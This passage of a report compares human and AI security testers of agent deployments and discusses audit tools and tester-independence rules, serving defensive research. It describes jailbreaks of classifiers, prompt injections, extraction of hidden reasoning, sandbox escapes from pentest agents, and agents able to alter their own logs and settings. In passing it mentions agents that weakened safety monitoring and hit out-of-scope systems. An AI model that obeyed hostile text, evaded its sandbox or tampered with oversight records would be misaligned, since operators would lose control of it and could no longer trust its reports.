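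So little overlap suggests that the testers missed many flaws. Ecologists estimate how many species a survey missed by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. Here that gives about 95 missed flaws (39² / 16), so the ten professionals together may have found only a third of the flaws. The estimate is crude, and many of the missing flaws could be trivial.

The known flaws still set an upper limit on each tester's recall. Both versions of ARTEMIS exploited a flaw that no professional had found, so the network had at least 50 flaws. The best professional therefore found at most 26% of the flaws, the better version of ARTEMIS at most 18%, and the average professional at most 14%.

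Each professional still found at least one critical flaw, so none would have given the network a clean report. A tester with low recall is less likely to miss every flaw when there are many. Suppose a tester has a 14% chance of finding each flaw, independently. With 50 flaws, the tester is almost certain to find at least one. With five left, the chance is 53%, and with one left, it is 14%. The risk of a false clean report therefore grows as the operator fixes the flaws that earlier tests found.

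Some of the low overlap comes from the size of the network, since people with ten hours to test 8,000 machines will look in different places. Testers of a single sandbox would examine many of the same settings, so their findings would probably overlap more.

### What ARTEMIS missed, and what it cost

ARTEMIS worked through text commands and had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool that runs in a browser, but ARTEMIS reported only minor misconfigurations in the same tool before moving on. Working through text also helped ARTEMIS find the one flaw that all the professionals missed. It was on an old server whose pages would not load in modern browsers, and the professionals gave up on that server.

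It also raised more false alarms. In one case it reported successful logins when the server had sent it back to the login page, a mistake that a person looking at the screen would be unlikely to make.

Lin and colleagues then chose four flaws that the professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail. It found each flaw with at least one of the hints, but found none when the hint was purely informational. The researchers conclude that its main difficulty was recognising a likely flaw, and that it usually had the technical skill to exploit one. This gives operators a reason to name what an agent should check, although they can only name risks they have thought of.

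At the hourly costs in the study, the ARTEMIS agents cost about $30 per valid flaw over ten hours with GPT-5 alone and $66 with the mixed models, compared with $290 for the professionals. Those figures exclude the time people spent sorting real findings from false ones, and the time of the researcher who watched the agents throughout in case they did something dangerous.

The study has several limitations. Its test was shorter than a normal penetration test, which lasts one to two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would usually have blocked. The study had too few testers for meaningful significance tests, and the people who built ARTEMIS also designed the scoring.

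Newer models have replaced all the ones ARTEMIS used. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes rapid progress since then, including one research agent whose success rate reportedly rose by a factor of 16 to 25. Its section on 2026 addresses whether off-the-shelf models now beat human penetration testers, mostly with evidence from vendors and benchmarks. For example, the company XBOW reported that its commercial agent solved about 85% of a benchmark that XBOW had written.

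Results like these can be a poor guide to performance on a live network. Incalmo had matched junior penetration testers, according to the same paper, but it found nothing in the university test. Nobody appears to have repeated that test with 2026 models. The 2026 comparisons with human testers come mainly from AI developers and cover narrower tasks.

### GPT-Red and human attackers

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacker model for internal use, to find prompt injections that work on its own products. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and practised against other models that were learning to resist it. OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares it with human red-teamers on scenarios that OpenAI recreated internally from an earlier prompt injection contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. The target was GPT-5.1, already an old model by then.

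Part of that gap comes from access to the target. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), also reports results for the ordinary GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without trying it out, and considerably better when it could test drafts on the target first. GPT-Red could also test its drafts, and it had special training as well.

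The contest also fixed the scenarios and goals in advance, so it measured how well an attacker exploits a given opening but not how well it finds one, which an auditor has to do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red isn't better than human red-teamers in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

OpenAI ran this comparison on its own copy of the contest. It keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it, which is sensible but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

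In another test, GPT-Red attacked a working deployment, an agent that Andon Labs had built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent took orders and set prices. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. Success is easy to judge in this test because changes such as the new price can be checked directly.

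OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack a Codex agent running GPT-5.4 mini in ten scenarios where the gowas to make the agent leak data. GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier scenarios but stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red continued to make progress. This is close to a self-audit, because OpenAI's model was attacking OpenAI's own agent product. But no human testers took part, and because GPT-Red was looking for prompt injections, the results provide little evidence about whether it would notice a bad permission rule.

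OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Direct injections, which arrive in the conversation, now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol only about once in 2,000 attempts (0.05%) when GPT-Red writes them. The model is less secure against unfamiliar attacks. Wallace and colleagues kept some tasks and some of the strongest attacks out of training. The held-out tests used indirect injections, hidden in material such as web pages and files, and GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of them, depending on the set.

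The two results cover different kinds of attack, and labelling errors may have lowered the second. Still, a developer that looked only at the 0.05% figure would be too confident, because GPT-5.6 had trained against the same attacker. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the original contest, apart from one case that the grader scored wrongly. This result is more reassuring, although those attackers were not adapting to GPT-5.6.

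### Anvil and the bounty hunters

Anthropic's automated attacker, Anvil, is built from Claude and mostly attacks the safeguards around Claude. Its targets include a set of classifiers, separate models that block requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic had already paid outside researchers bounties for jailbreaks, prompts that get past these safeguards.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, in an October 2026 update, compares an automated system with human submissions to its bounties. The company paired eight questions from the bounties with three generations of classifiers, giving 24 combinations. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

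Anthropic judged the severity of the jailbreaks itself. It also decided that it had met its own goal of building a system whose findings were more substantial than those of its bounties. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) points out that the company presented no independent validation. Anthropic has said elsewhere that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, so another judge might have scored some of the combinations differently. Publishing the jailbreaks would be dangerous, but a government institute could score them in private without knowing which came from people.

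According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's November post about Anvil, testers in one bounty spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a highly severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

However, the humans tried a wider range of strategies. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the attacks into 54 types. The humans had used 48 of these and Anvil 36, with 30 used by both. Anvil was usually better at carrying out a strategy, scoring higher on 21 of the 30 shared types, and the strategies that only humans used tended to be less effective. But an audit by Anvil alone would have left a third of the known types untried. These counts depend on how Claude grouped the attacks, and Anvil is itself built from Claude.

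The result of one cybersecurity test depended heavily on who defined success. Outside expert teams attempted 22 of 24 task-model combinations and reported succeeding in 11. Anthropic reviewed their records and rejected nine of these successes because the experts used a second, less protected model to write or run part of the attack. Anvil succeeded in all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours.

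Anthropic's strict definition makes sense for measuring how well one model's safeguards work, but a real attacker could use a second model, as the experts did. The experts succeeded in 9% of their attempts under the strict definition and 50% under the looser one.

Anthropic also tested whether attackers could get its models to reveal their hidden reasoning. Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. If both had been equally likely to succeed on each request, Anvil would have had a lead this large by chance only about 0.4% of the time (1/236), so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, Anvil's advantage may partly come from earlier human work, because Anthropic's researchers can give it strategies to start from. The worst leaks found by Anvil and by the human experts were about equally severe.

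The experts probably used scripts or models of their own too. 凤凰网 reports that their first substantial leak took more than 27 hours, which works out to about one request per second, too fast to keep up by hand for that long. If so, the test compared two kinds of automation, one of which people directed.

As Anthropic improved its protection against these leaks, the share of old attacks that got past it fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. There is also some evidence from real traffic, where the success rate of extraction attempts fell from 33.8% to zero for Fable 5.1, but only from 18.6% to 8.1% for Opus 5. Anthropic had made other changes too and doesn't attribute all of the improvement to Anvil. The Opus 5 result shows that protection can stop almost all of a collection of old attacks while some attempts by real users still succeed.

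An ordinary customer couldn't easily copy this method. When Anthropic left the attacking model's safeguards on, those safeguards blocked 97% of the sessions, most at the first request. The model's developer can switch them off, but a standard Claude model may refuse an operator's request to attack a deployment, as Claude Code refused the Stanford researchers.

### Flaws that outsiders found in ChatGPT Agent

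The best-documented case of outside testers finding security flaws a developer had missed involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could browse the web and use a computer for its user. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its security in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, these could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they were logged in.

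CAISI had early access to the agent, which helped it understand the design, and later tested the released version. The flaws were therefore in a product people could already use, and OpenAI's own security testing had missed them.

CAISI first thought other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. It then got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack on the model itself, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report.

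A less persistent tester might have found both flaws and rated them harmless. An agent auditing itself could make the same mistake, and its report would be falsely reassuring even though it listed everything the agent found. CAISI's team included experts in both conventional security and agent security, which OpenAI says helped them see the connection.

AISI, its British counterpart, worked on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It began in May 2025 and continued through both launches that summer, with meetings about once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned product settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, which is close to the kind of configuration flaw a deployment audit should catch.

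AISI had far more access than a normal outside tester. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policy documents and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The company acknowledges that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for a real attacker to find.

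Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* also reports that government testers found a range of vulnerabilities in the company's classifiers before and after deployment.

These cases show that outside testers can find flaws a developer's own tests miss, but not how many. Neither company has published how many flaws its own staff had already found, so nobody can calculate what share the staff missed. Models from 2025 were weaker testers than those OpenAI used in its October 2026 exercise, so a current model might have found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent before release.

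CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. The agent could help expose its own flaws when a skilled outsider directed it, which suggests that direction is part of what a self-audit lacks.

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) discuss two penetration tests of proprietary agent products from 2025. They argue that many vulnerabilities in AI systems belong to classes that have long recurred in older computer systems. If so, a model's training data will have covered most of these classes, and the harder part is recognising one in an unfamiliar setting, which ARTEMIS had trouble doing.

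### The testers side by side

The recall figures in this table are upper limits, because they count only the 50 flaws known to exist in the university network.

| | Professionals | ARTEMIS | GPT-Red and Anvil | CAISI and AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 6% to 26% | 12% and 18% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Precision | 97% overall | 55% and 82% | No comparable figure | Not published |
| Cost | $2,000 each | $18 and $59 an hour | No figure per test | Not published |
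| Speed | About 10 hours of work | 10 hours scored | Half an hour to two days for Anvil | Weeks to months |
| Access | Student account | Student account | Repeated attempts on the target | Early access, plus unreleased safeguards for AISI |
| Incentive | Flat fee | Its designers ran the study | Developer tests its own products | Public bodies with voluntary access |

In the university test, people's clearest advantage over agents was precision, meaning that a larger share of the flaws they reported were real. Having a second program or person check each of the agents' findings can partly make up for this, and false alarms that are easy to dismiss may be worth tolerating if the agents also find more real flaws. Agents are cheaper and faster, which matters for a deployment that changes every week and can't wait for a yearly penetration test.

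Outside testers have incentives too. Someone who earns a bounty for each finding has a reason to exaggerate its severity, and a government institute that relies on voluntary access has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. These pressures differ from the developer's own, so it still helps to have both the developer and outsiders test the system.

### The missing comparison

No public study has tested the same agent deployment with a self-audit, an outside agent and human testers, so every comparison between them is indirect.

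In the university test, people and agents tested the same system, but it was an ordinary network that none of the agents had set up. GPT-Red and the human red-teamers attacked the same model in a prompt injection contest, and Anvil and the bounty hunters attacked the same classifiers. CAISI tested an agent product but didn't compare its results with those of a separate agent. The experiments on same-model and cross-model review compared the reviewers directly, but they used written code and documents.

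An operator can't simply combine these results. ARTEMIS started with a student account and no inside knowledge, whereas a self-auditing agent may know where the configuration files are and what the system is for, which could raise its recall above the 18% ceiling for ARTEMIS. It may also repeat the mistakes it made when it set the system up, which would lower its recall. The existing evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

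In a direct test, researchers would plant flaws in copies of real deployments. The agent that configured each deployment, a fresh instance of the same model, another developer's model and a group of professionals would then audit the copies with the same access and the same number of hours. Some copies should have no planted flaws, so that the researchers can also measure false alarms. The people scoring the reports shouldn't know who wrote them.

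The researchers would need about 80 planted flaws for each kind of tester to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that finds 80% of flaws from one that finds 60%. They would have to spread the flaws over many deployments, because a tester who misunderstands one system may miss everything in it. The experiment would be large, but an AI developer or a government institute could probably afford it, given that the fees for all ten professionals in the university study came to $20,000.

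## Audit tools for agent deployments and attacks on the auditor

Operators can already use tools to check agent deployments. Some tools check code and settings against fixed rules, but they miss problems the rule writers didn't think of. Others use a language model to look for weaknesses and then attack a running copy of the agent, though hostile text in the deployment can mislead the model.

### Scanning with fixed rules

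Agent Audit, which Zhang and colleagues released in March 2026, reads an agent's code and configuration without running the agent. It sorts the files by type and passes them to four scanners. One follows data through Python code to see whether text from a user or a model can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a system command. The others look for stored passwords and keys, risky Model Context Protocol settings and excessive privileges.

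The tool then merges duplicate findings and gives each a confidence score. It treats scores of 0.92 or more as requiring immediate action and hides findings below 0.30 as likely false alarms. A risky data flow inside one of the agent's tools starts at 0.90. If the code appears to clean the data first, the score falls to a fifth of that, 0.18, so the tool would normally hide the finding even if the cleaning was inadequate.

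Agent Audit missed only two of the 42 flaws in its own test set, both in a sample that wasn't written in Python, the tool's main language. All six of its false alarms came from rules about Model Context Protocol settings. It doesn't follow data from one function to another, so it can miss flaws that arise only when functions interact. It can scan 22,000 lines in under a second, which makes it practical to run after every change.

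Agent Audit did much worse on two real applications. *AgentLens* tested it on Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and on the coding agent Aider. The paper confirmed none of its findings on Langflow and three on Aider. Some of the false alarms were dummy keys in test files, which Agent Audit's scoring is meant to discount. However, *AgentLens* presents a competing tool, and it counted a flaw only if the flaw led to a security violation in the running agent. By that standard, a real key left in a settings file might not count, although an operator should still remove it.

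### OpenClaw's built-in audit

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, has a built-in security audit. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* advises operators to run the audit after any configuration change and before exposing the assistant to a network. The ordinary audit compares settings and file permissions with a fixed list of checks. A deeper version also tries to connect to the running program and scans the code of installed plugins.

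The command can also repair a few problems, mainly by restricting who can message the assistant in groups and who can read its files. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the repair option doesn't change passwords, turn off tools or reduce network exposure, so a successful repair could still leave serious problems.

Several checks look for settings that undermine each other. For example, the audit warns an operator who has disabled the file-editing tools but left the agent a shell that can change the same files. This is much like the laptop case, where a control on one route left another open. A fixed rule can catch this kind of flaw if someone has already thought of the combination.

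OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* also lists the audit's limits. The deep scan reads at most 500 source files per plugin and shows a warning if it reaches that limit, so the operator knows the scan was incomplete. The documentation gives no recall or false-alarm rate, so the operator cannot calculate how reliable a clean result is.

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is simpler still. Security staff answer seven questions, including whether the agent keeps a clear record of its actions and whether they have tested it against prompt injection. The questions may remind them of a missing control, but nothing checks whether the answers are right.

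### Confirming flaws in a running agent

AgentLens, from November 2026, needs an agent's source code and a test environment in which to run it. It works in several steps:

1. It maps the agent's functions, tools and memory, and how data and commands pass between them.
2. It marks possible weaknesses on the map, using public vulnerability reports and a search by Claude Code, and records the agent's guardrails.
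3. It traces paths from places where outside text enters to operations that could do damage.
4. A model writes a test for each path and builds it into a realistic task of up to five turns.
5. AgentLens runs the task and checks whether the agent actually violated a security rule.

AgentLens followed 70 paths in five open-source coding agents, including Aider, and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, taking about 40 minutes per agent. It also found 11 in Langflow, where Agent Audit had no confirmed findings. Security experts reviewed the evaluation's findings. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities these applications contain, and *AgentLens* acknowledges that it can't establish how many remain in the five agents.

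To measure recall, the researchers collected 20 publicly known vulnerabilities in one version of OpenClaw. AgentLens found 15 of them, a recall of 75%, and raised no false alarms. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. If half of all deployments had a serious flaw, a deployment that received a clean report from a tester with 75% recall would still have a 20% chance of being seriously flawed. That chance ranges from 8% to 33% for recall values within the confidence interval.

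Recall may be lower for undiscovered flaws, since these 20 were all easy enough for somebody to find. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that AgentLens used, might also have learned about some of them in training. But on its own it found only 0, 2 and 2 of the 20 in three attempts, so memory probably explains little of the result.

Those three attempts are discouraging for the simplest kind of self-audit, in which an operator just asks a model to look for problems, though newer models would probably do better. The 20 flaws were in OpenClaw's own software, so the test doesn't show how well either approach would find an operator's mistakes in a particular installation.

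Five repeat runs on Aider each confirmed seven or eight flaws. But they all reused the same map, so the results might vary more if the model had to search for weaknesses each time.

### The trusted-auditor assumption

*AgentLens* assumes that the auditor is trusted and the environment is uncompromised. An agent that audits the environment it already runs in may violate both assumptions.

By the time of the audit, the agent may have read messages, web pages and files from strangers and saved some of that text in its workspace. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that even pasted logs and code can carry hostile instructions. Monperrus raises the same concern about agents that review code. *ALIBI* (2026), which studies whether source code comments can make model-based detectors miss vulnerabilities, attributes the weakness to detectors accepting what the comments claim rather than being unable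 to see the vulnerable code.

The agent may also be able to alter the record of its own actions. OpenClaw keeps transcripts on the same disk as its other data, and its *Secrets, storage, and logs* says that any process with access to the files can read them. If the agent's account can also write to those files, the agent can change them. OpenClaw recommends running agents under separate user accounts or on separate machines for stronger isolation.

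An agent's settings can be just as exposed. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a hand-maintained list of settings that the agent was not supposed to change. The list fell behind as OpenClaw's developers added new settings, so a misled model with access to a privileged tool could make lasting unsafe changes, including to the settings for telemetry, the data a program sends out about its own activity.

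OpenClaw's audit has a partial defence against this kind of interference. Operators can filter out findings they have decided to accept, and an agent with permission to run shell commands may be able to filter out findings too. But whenever a filter is active, the report includes a notice that nobody can suppress.

An agent can damage the evidence without being malicious or under an attacker's control. The two OpenAI agents that weakened safety monitoring in October did so during routine coding work.

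AgentLens would have part of the same problem on a compromised deployment, because Claude Code reads the deployment's files while looking for weaknesses. Testing each suspected flaw in a running agent guards against invented findings, but it won't reveal a weakness that Claude Code was misled into leaving out.

### When the system under test is hostile

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) tested what an attacker can do to a security agent by controlling only the system the agent is inspecting. The researchers examined 12 popular open-source penetration-testing agents, using seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Nine of the agents offered a container, a common kind of sandbox, and seven had guardrails such as lists of forbidden commands or limits on which systems they could test. The researchers turned on these protections wherever they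 were optional.

All 12 agents were vulnerable to some degree. The attacker could take control of the environment where the agent ran its commands and use it against other systems. In 10 cases, the attacker also reached the operator's machine or its network. Three of those 10 agents had no sandbox, so the sandbox failed in seven of the nine agents that had one. The researchers found no reliable way to escape the other two sandboxes, which belonged to STRIX and ARTEMIS (the agent that came second in the university test).

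The guardrails did little because they mostly checked the text of a command before it ran and didn't limit what the operating system would execute once a command passed. Many of the containers also had more privileges than they needed, partly because some security tools require low-level network access. An operator who loosens a sandbox so that an agent can audit it takes a similar risk, because an intruder who is already inside may gain more access.

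Pasquini and colleagues work at Cracken, a security company with its own AI testing product, so they have a commercial interest in finding open-source alternatives weak. But the agents' code is public, so others can check the claims more easily.

### Sending a second copy

An operator who suspects that an agent has obeyed hostile text might use a fresh copy of the same model to investigate, but the copy may obey the text too.

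*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

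Those rates include failed attempts, so they understate the danger to a copy that reads text that has already worked once. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If such text misled the copy half the time, and the copy otherwise found 80% of flaws, it would find only 40% overall.

Using a different model as the inspector isn't necessarily safer. The 44 sampled attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the sampled attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An operator should therefore choose an inspector that resists prompt injection well, rather than assume that any model from another developer is safe enough.

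These figures are only a rough guide to audits. The reruns repeated the original task, and a model told to look for signs of an attack might be more suspicious. Newer models have also replaced most of those in the competition.

### Scanners and logs outside the agent's reach

The best answer to these problems is an audit that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. A fixed-rule scanner matches patterns and doesn't treat the text it reads as instructions. An intruder can still defeat it by changing the scanner or its settings. Agent Audit, for instance, accepts a settings file that can exclude folders or turn off rules, so the operator should keep that file where the agent can't edit it.

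The operator should also run the scanner themselves and read its output directly. If the agent runs it and summarises the results, the operator again sees only what a model reports.

Logs stored on another machine can preserve evidence if the agent cannot edit or delete them. They are most useful when the network filter or the software around the agent writes the entries, since an agent that writes its own log can record something false. An investigator can then compare the agent's report with the record of what it did. If a model reads the logs, hostile text in the entries could mislead it too.

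| Method | What it can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | Known risky patterns in Python code, stored keys, tool settings | Flaws that span several functions, or whether an attacker could trigger a flaw |
| AgentLens | Whether a suspected flaw causes a security violation in a running agent | Weaknesses missing from its map |
| OpenClaw's audit | Permissions, access rules and conflicting settings in one installation | Problems outside its list of checks |
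| Logs kept elsewhere | Actions that passed through a recorded channel | Unrecorded actions, or flaws that nobody has used |

Pasquini and colleagues go further and recommend designing the deployment as if the model will act maliciously. They would keep keys out of the environment where the agent runs commands, send its network traffic through a filter outside that environment, and let only the user change the rules. An agent can still look for flaws in such a deployment, and the operator can reproduce whatever it finds. If hostile text persuades the agent to report that everything is secure, it still cannot read the keys or change the filter.

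## What security rules require of a tester's independence

Security rules have long restricted who may test a system, because the people who built or run it have reasons to overlook its flaws. The US government, the payment-card industry and the EU's financial sector all have such rules. All three let at least some organisations use their own staff as testers, provided the testers are independent of the work they test.

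### The rules for human testers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal agencies. Its control CA-8(1) calls for "an independent penetration testing agent or team", where "agent" doesn't mean an AI agent. NIST's guidance, which graphgrc's *NIST 800-53v5* reproduces, defines these testers as individuals or groups with no actual or perceived conflict of interest in developing, operating or managing the target system.

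The guidance refers readers to CA-2(1), a broader control on independent assessors in the catalogue's section on assessment (*CA*). Under CA-2(1), assessors must not assess their own work, but they can come from another part of the same organisation.

Businesses that handle card payments follow the card industry's standard, PCI DSS. It requires penetration tests from inside the network (WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*) and from outside it (WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*) at least once a year and after any significant upgrade or change. The tester can be a qualified employee or an outside firm, but must have "organizational independence". In *Penetration Testing*, its guide to the standard, the security firm GuidePoint Security takes this to mean that the tester has no influence over how the tested systems are configured.

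Article 26 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms chosen by their regulators to run threat-led penetration tests, normally at least every three years. Testers imitate the methods of real attackers against live systems. According to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27*, a firm can use its own testers only if a regulator has approved their use and verified that the firm has dedicated enough resources and avoided conflicts of interest in designing and running the test.

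Even then, the firm must use outside testers for every third test. A firm that tests only once every three years could therefore go nine years between outside tests. The largest banks must always use outside testers. The EU allows internal testers so that firms can draw on resources they already have, according to a recital to the Act reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. For DORA's more routine tests, the Dutch regulator AFM tells firms to ensure that internal testers have no vested interest in the results.

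### Applying the rules to an agent

These rules describe people, so applying them to an agent requires some interpretation. If the agent counts as a tool, independence depends on the person who directs it. In the laptop example, the developer who wrote the permission rules also starts the audit and decides what to do with the findings. That audit isn't independent, even if the developer uses another company's model. A separate security team running the same audit would plausibly satisfy PCI DSS, even with a fresh copy of the model that set up the system.

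If the agent itself counts as the tester, the fresh copy is assessing its own work. Although the copy took no part in the original session, it is more like the same engineer with no memory of the job than a colleague with different training and experience. An agent that can edit its own settings also has the kind of influence that GuidePoint rules out.

The table shows how four arrangements fare under each reading, assuming that the model helped to configure the deployment.

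| Who runs the audit, and with what | If the agent is a tool | If the agent is the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator, fresh copy of the same model | Not independent | Not independent |
| Administrator, another developer's model | Not independent | Probably independent |
| Separate team, fresh copy of the same model | Probably independent | Not independent |
| Separate team, another developer's model | Probably independent | Probably independent |

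Only the last arrangement passes on both readings, and under DORA it would still need a regulator's approval if the team was in-house.

A tester can meet the independence rules and still share blind spots with the people who built the system, because the rules cover conflicts of interest and don't require the tester to make different mistakes from the builders. This is a smaller problem when the testers and builders are human, since they rarely have as much in common as two copies of one model. An operator who relies on agents would have to add their own requirement, such as using a model from another developer that has done well at finding planted flaws.

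One of DORA's conditions does help. Even a firm that uses its own testers must get its threat intelligence, the research on which attackers to imitate and how they work, from an outside company. An operator could apply this idea cheaply by having an outsider list what the agent must check. The outsider might include stored credentials that the operator forgot to mention, but the list wouldn't help if the agent examined the right setting and misjudged it.

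The rules on competence and liability are also hard to apply to agents. NIST expects penetration testing to go beyond automated scanning and testers to have demonstrable skills and experience, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*. GuidePoint says that PCI assessors ask about a tester's certifications, experience, methods and tools. An agent has no career history, but its operator could report the share of planted flaws it found in tests, which is arguably better evidence than a certificate.

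DORA requires testers to have insurance that covers misconduct and negligence, so some person or company would have to be accountable for the agent. This requirement is sensible, since agents in AISI's July test targeted real systems outside their scope.

### The rules for frontier AI

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the EU's main guidance for developers of the most capable models. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired its working groups on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models.

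According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

These evaluations assess the risks that a model poses rather than the environment it runs in. The chapter deals with security separately, and its security measures mainly protect the model from theft and unauthorised access, though they also include sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out. The first exemption would make little sense for an audit of those sandboxes, because the environments of two equally safe models can contain quite different mistakes.

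The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) comes closer to covering containment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies are supposed to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The controls should ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

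An auditor who took that last goal seriously would need to test sandboxes and network filters. But a company and its auditor could agree on something narrower, such as reviewing how often a model tries to break out. The accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

In early December, the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) set deadlines. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing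 their work.

Because of the order of these dates, a company may have an auditor for a month before it has standards to audit against, and it might be tempted to ask the auditor to help write them. The auditor would then be partly assessing its own work, which CA-2(1) forbids.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai warns that a firm could help design the controls it later reviews, or accept a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement. Desai's company sells this kind of assessment, so it would benefit from stricter rules, but the NIST and EU rules show that such definitions are possible.

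Desai's proposed remedies include disclosing commercial relationships before work begins, stating what an assessment left out, and having an independent reviewer check its quality. METR already did some of this in the report on OpenAI's July incident, where it disclosed its free model access and the limits on its scope. These disclosures helped readers judge how far to trust the findings, but they didn't give METR more access.

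Most companies that use agents have not signed the accord and do not develop the models they run. If one of them gives an agent too much access to its own network, neither the accord nor the EU code requires an outside check.

### Automated scans and human exercises

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* recommends scanning agent deployments automatically, both on a schedule and whenever they change. People should then lead regular red-team exercises that cover attacks specific to agents, such as prompt injection and tool misuse. The guidance also advises companies to adjust the frequency to each deployment's risk and to track every finding until it is fixed.

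AWS wants testers in the human exercises to explore new scenarios that suit the particular agent. This matches Anthropic's experience with its bounties, where people tried more kinds of attack than Anvil did. AWS also wants the attackers and defenders to review the results together so that the defenders can improve their alarms.

For the automated part, AWS recommends its own product, AWS Security Agent, which runs penetration tests on demand. The guidance doesn't require either the agent or the human team to be independent of the people who run the deployment, so a company could follow it fully and still fail the PCI DSS independence requirement.

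Auditors are also combining the two approaches. Desai describes a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It pairs a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents.

### The case for outsiders and the case for insiders

The Aerospace Corporation, which publishes security requirements for spacecraft, justifies independent assessment by saying that it reduces bias and uncovers blind spots in internal reviews. This is a plausible reason for a rule, but it isn't a measurement. Better evidence is that CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's own testing had missed. But CAISI's team was unusually skilled, and an equally skilled team inside OpenAI might have found them too.

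There is stronger evidence that a different tester helps, whether or not that tester is an outsider. In the university network test, the ten professionals mostly found different flaws, though none of them worked for the university's IT department. Outsiders are more likely than colleagues to bring different habits, but a separate internal team can also provide some of that variety.

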